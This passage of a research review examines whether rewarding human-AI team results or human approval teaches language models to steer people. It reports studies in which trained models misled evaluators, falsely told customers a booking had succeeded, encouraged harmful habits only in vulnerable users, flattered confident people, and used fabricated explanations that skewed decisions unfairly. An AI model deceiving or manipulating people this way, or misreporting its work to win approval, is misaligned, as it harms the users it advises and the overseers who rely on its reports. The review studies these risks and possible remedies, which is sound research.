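Even for ordinary AI systems, evidence from practice is thin. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Most reported benefits for teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes one of the few randomised results, on screening cancer patients for clinical trials. Teams of people and AI were as accurate as people reading the charts by hand and took much less time, a gain in team utility that accuracy alone would not show.

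## Does rewarding team results teach a model to steer people?

A model trained on a team loss can lower that loss by giving better answers or by getting people to follow the answers it already gives. Ordinary log-loss rewards only better answers, so the team loss adds an incentive to influence people, whether or not the developer wants one.

### What extra reliance is worth

Let M be the model's accuracy, H the person's accuracy without help, and r the share of cases on which the person follows the model. If people follow the model equally often on every kind of case, then

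team accuracy = r × M + (1 − r) × H

A small change dM in the model's accuracy and a small change dr in reliance together change the team's accuracy by

r × dM + (M − H) × dr

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and the person follows the model half the time. The team is right 70% of the time. Raising reliance from 50% to 60% would bring the team to 72%, and so would raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 84%. A model at the limit of its capacity may be unable to become more accurate, but more confident wording could raise reliance without improving its answers.

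The incentive to increase reliance grows as the model becomes more accurate. If the model is right 95% of the time, raising reliance by ten points helps the team as much as raising the model's accuracy by seven points, and accuracy can rise by only five. If the model is less accurate than the person, M − H is negative, and the loss rewards the model for being followed less.

More reliance on an accurate model improves the average decision, but it also means following more of the model's mistakes. If the person's mistakes are independent of the model's, the figures above give these effects:

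| Change in the person's behaviour | Change in team accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follows right answers 10 points more often | +3.2 points |
| Follows wrong answers 10 points more often | −1.2 points |
| Follows all answers 10 points more often | +2.0 points |
| Follows right answers 10 points more often and wrong ones 10 points less often | +4.4 points |

The team loss rewards discernment more than twice as much as general persuasion. But a model can improve people's discernment only if it has some signal of when it is wrong. Without that signal, it can still gain the two points by persuading people whether it is right or wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues' altered display probably worked this way on the painting task.

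### Telling help from manipulation

Advice is meant to influence people, so influence alone can't be the test of manipulation. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after seeing a model's honest 90% confidence estimate has been influenced too. Better tests are whether the message is true, whether the person would endorse it if they knew why the system chose it and how the case turned out, and whether it helps on the cases where the model is wrong.

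The table applies these questions to methods from earlier sections. The answers about endorsement are guesses, because none of the studies asked people.

| Method | Is it true? | Would the person endorse it? | Does it help when the model is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibrated at each level of the person's own confidence | Yes | Probably | Yes, if low confidence makes people check |
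| Overstated confidence | No | Probably not | No |
| Agreeing with confident people to earn their trust | Not when it repeats their mistakes | Probably not | No |
| Training against a simulated listener (LACIE) | Mostly | Probably | Yes, people accepted 17 wrong answers instead of 32 |

The truth test is the easiest to apply, but a message can pass it by leaving things out. The question about wrong cases is the easiest to measure if the developer knows the right answers. Endorsement is hard to measure in advance, but researchers can ask people again after they see the result.

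### Explanations built from a model of the person

Many AI advisors show an explanation beside their recommendation, often a score for how much each piece of information counted for or against the answer. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether they could steer people toward a particular decision by choosing these scores. People judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. The AI advisors were right between 62% and 86% of the time.

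The researchers recorded the decisions 272 people made after seeing recommendations with various explanations. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict the decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time. They then picked a target decision for each case and used the same gradient method as in training to adjust the explanation until the network predicted that people would make that decision. The scores in the adjusted explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation overall.

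They didn't need access to the AI advisor, and the adjustment began from random numbers. The explanations people saw were therefore not the advisor's reasons, so they fail the truth test whatever their purpose.

In the harmful version, the targets discriminated between groups, for example "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. New participants saw the same recommendations with either the adjusted explanations or ones from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The adjusted explanations made people's decisions significantly more unfair on income, reoffending and text bias, by at least one of two measures. The effect on toxicity was only marginally significant.

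The helpful version used the same procedure with different targets. Li and Yin set each target with a formula that combined the person's unaided answer with the AI's recommendation and was generally more accurate than either. People's accuracy rose significantly on every task except toxicity, where they were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations.

The helpful version passes the test on wrong cases, at least on average, but it gives the person very little say. The formula has already determined the answer, and the explanation is meant to get the person to choose it. A system that openly used the formula's answer would be a form of combination, and everyone would know that the decision came from the formula.

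People did not seem to notice either version. Their ratings of transparency, usefulness and trust in the AI did not differ significantly from those of people who saw ordinary explanations. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with.

The datasets are small, between 630 and 1,200 decisions per task. Developers who train models for team performance collect the same kind of data to build an acceptance model. Li and Yin argue that such records need protection because anyone who has them can build a tool for steering people.

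### Reward for approval

Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF therefore rewards approval, whereas a team loss rewards an outcome, the correctness of the final decision.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how far human approval and correctness can differ. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly. Because no large set of human judgements existed for the programs, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests,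 which resembles how their evaluators checked code.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

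Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a serious objection to these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could not check whether answers were correct, and the answering model had no way to learn to answer correctly.

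They reran the setting that used general chatbot preferences, this time with full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but again the reward did not rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, though they found that training had cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary practice.

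The reliance formula may explain why the shortened passages mattered so much. A model that can't raise M can improve its score only by raising r. This is a concern for team training, because a team loss is most useful when limited capacity or missing information keeps the model from being right everywhere. Training also rewards persuasion most, relative to accuracy, under those conditions.

### Targeting the people who reward it

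Approval can come from users as well as paid evaluators, for example through thumbs-up buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this by having language models play the users. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the simulated ratings in several rounds.

In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the customer could not see. Customers tended to give negative ratings when the chatbot reported the error. Over a few rounds, it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to pursue, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

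The researchers then made only some of these users vulnerable. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

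The simulation's weak point is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of its users reward bad advice, so it doesn't show how common such people are. It does show that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few, and average team accuracy can hide it too.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They treat training as reweighting the answers the original model could give. This multiplies the probability of an answer with reward R by e^(βR), where β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

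Take a question that implies a false belief. Let p be the probability that the original model agrees with it, m₁ the average multiplier for answers that agree, and m₀ the average for answers that correct the user. The probability of agreeing then changes by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

If the original model agrees 20% of the time and the multipliers are 1.5 and 1, training raises agreement to about 27%. If it agrees 1% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 1.5%. Training therefore adds little agreement when the original model rarely agrees with false beliefs.

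The sign depends only on which kind of answer has the larger average multiplier. With weak training, that is the kind with the higher average reward. With strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and that the model's behaviour drifted as a result in every configuration they tried. They also cite a 2025 OpenAI report that attributed a lapse in its model's behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

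### How much carries over to outcome rewards

Rewarding correct results removes the most obvious incentive for a model to mislead people. Customers who learn that no ticket exists would not reward the chatbot for saying that one does.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared the two kinds of feedback on a shopping assistant. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three items has it. The researchers trained one version on ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation. For the other version, the simulated shopper rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase turned out. They then tested both with 200 people:

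| | Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Value of the purchase | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable item scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores up to 1, depending on whether the shopper found the cheapest. With the first chatbot, people did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but they rated it slightly higher at the time.

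The second rating almost directly tests endorsement. The study also tested an easy case, because a shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment was right.

Wen and colleagues also trained their models on true correctness. Correctness rose, people's approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less than after training on approval. These results are encouraging, but they don't test a team loss, because the reward scored the model's own answer and ignored what the evaluator decided. It therefore rewarded M but never r. On the reading questions, the model's arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". A team loss would have rewarded more convincing arguments, including arguments for wrong answers if the model couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

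A correct outcome reward can even favor flattery if contradicting confident people reduces their trust in the model, as in the formula of Amin and colleagues. Suppose model B from the 100-case example improves until it is right on all 50 easy cases. It would then contradict the person on the five easy cases that the person gets wrong. Under the formula, the team would get 38.5 of the 50 hard cases right. If B repeated the person's five mistakes instead, the team would get 40. The team loss is lower for the flattering version, even though approval is not part of the loss.

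Mahmood and colleagues' experiment with real workers gives some reason to doubt the formula behind that result. The result also assumes that the person never accepts a correction when confident. If they accepted three of the five corrections, the honest version would be ahead by 1.5 cases.

When the outcome is measured also matters. In another setting by Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and rated the chatbot favorably, and the chatbot learned to leave out the harms. Rewarding an early outcome, such as how satisfied people were an hour later, would have had the same effect. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but many real decisions also have early benefits and later harms.

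### Skill that fades

The reliance formula treats H as fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other, so a model that never misleads anyone could still leave its users less able to work without it.

They argue that forgetting mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. But language models still make mistakes, and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement all at once. They cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas, even after they lost access to it.

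A score taken while people use the model can rise as their skill falls. Suppose that, over a year, reliance on the model in the first example grows from 50% to 90%, and the person's unaided accuracy drops from 60% to 40%:

| | Person alone | Team | Team's gain over the person | Team if the model's accuracy falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 55% |
| After a year | 40% | 76% | 36 points | 49% |

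The team's accuracy has improved, and its apparent gain over the person has more than tripled, mostly because the person has got worse. The person's loss of skill shows up only when the model fails, for example because the patients have changed. At 90% reliance, each point of lost skill lowers the measured team score by only a tenth of a point, so training does little to prevent this loss.

Advice doesn't necessarily have this effect. Noti and Chen's selective advice improved people's own first estimates, though a session of 50 defendants is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

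### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can train on the team loss with a calibration constraint, which requires the model's stated confidence to match its real accuracy. This rules out overstated confidence, but it also loses the benefit of exaggeration where people trust a good advisor too little, as on the painting task. The constraint doesn't cover explanations, tone or agreement, so a model could still use those to persuade people.

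Shapira and colleagues propose a similar constraint, that training must not make the model agree with false beliefs more often than the original model did. Among the models that meet this condition, they find the one closest to what ordinary preference training would produce, and show that a fixed penalty on agreeing answers is enough to reach it. In the example above, with β at 1, a penalty of about 0.41 would bring agreement back from 27% to 20%. The developer needs questions whose implied belief is known to be false. The constraint also stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what was already there.

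Training can treat r, how often people follow the model, as a fixed number. The model then earns r × dM for becoming more accurate and nothing for changing r. Mahmood and colleagues' confidence-based weights already work this way, but Amin and colleagues' loss and the altered confidence display let the model change r.

The drawback of a fixed r is that the model also gets no reward for helping people rely on it more wisely. In the first example, wiser reliance adds 4.4 points. A fixed r would also not reward a model for admitting doubt, which LACIE trains models to do.

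Liang and colleagues propose a narrower safeguard. The shopper still reacts to what the chatbot said, but a separate simulation determines how the purchase turns out, so the chatbot can't raise its reward by making the shopper too optimistic. This requires a simulator that predicts consequences reasonably well, and Liang and colleagues say that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate ones. Williams and colleagues list proposals for removing incentives to tamper with feedback, including 2022 work by Farquhar and others, but say it is unclear whether any of them is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

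Williams and colleagues also had a language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced harmful behaviour. But once lying was no longer rewarded, the booking chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. Such a question can be free of falsehoods, so a filter that looks for them would let it through. Mixing in standard safety examples helped little in the setting about harmful habits, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to detect.

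Developers can measure H directly by having people decide some cases without the model. If the team is right 70% of the time and the person alone 60%, withholding the model on 5% of cases lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point. Four hundred such cases would be enough to estimate a group's accuracy to within about five points. Twenty cases from one person would leave a margin of about 21 points, too wide to tell whether that person's skill has declined. Where withholding help could hurt someone, as in a hospital, the test can use old cases with known outcomes.

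Asking people to answer before they see the advice, as Noti and Chen did, measures their unaided skill on every case. It takes more of their time, and people who expect advice may put less effort into their first answer. A fair comparison also needs some people who have never used the model, because current users' unaided accuracy may already have fallen.
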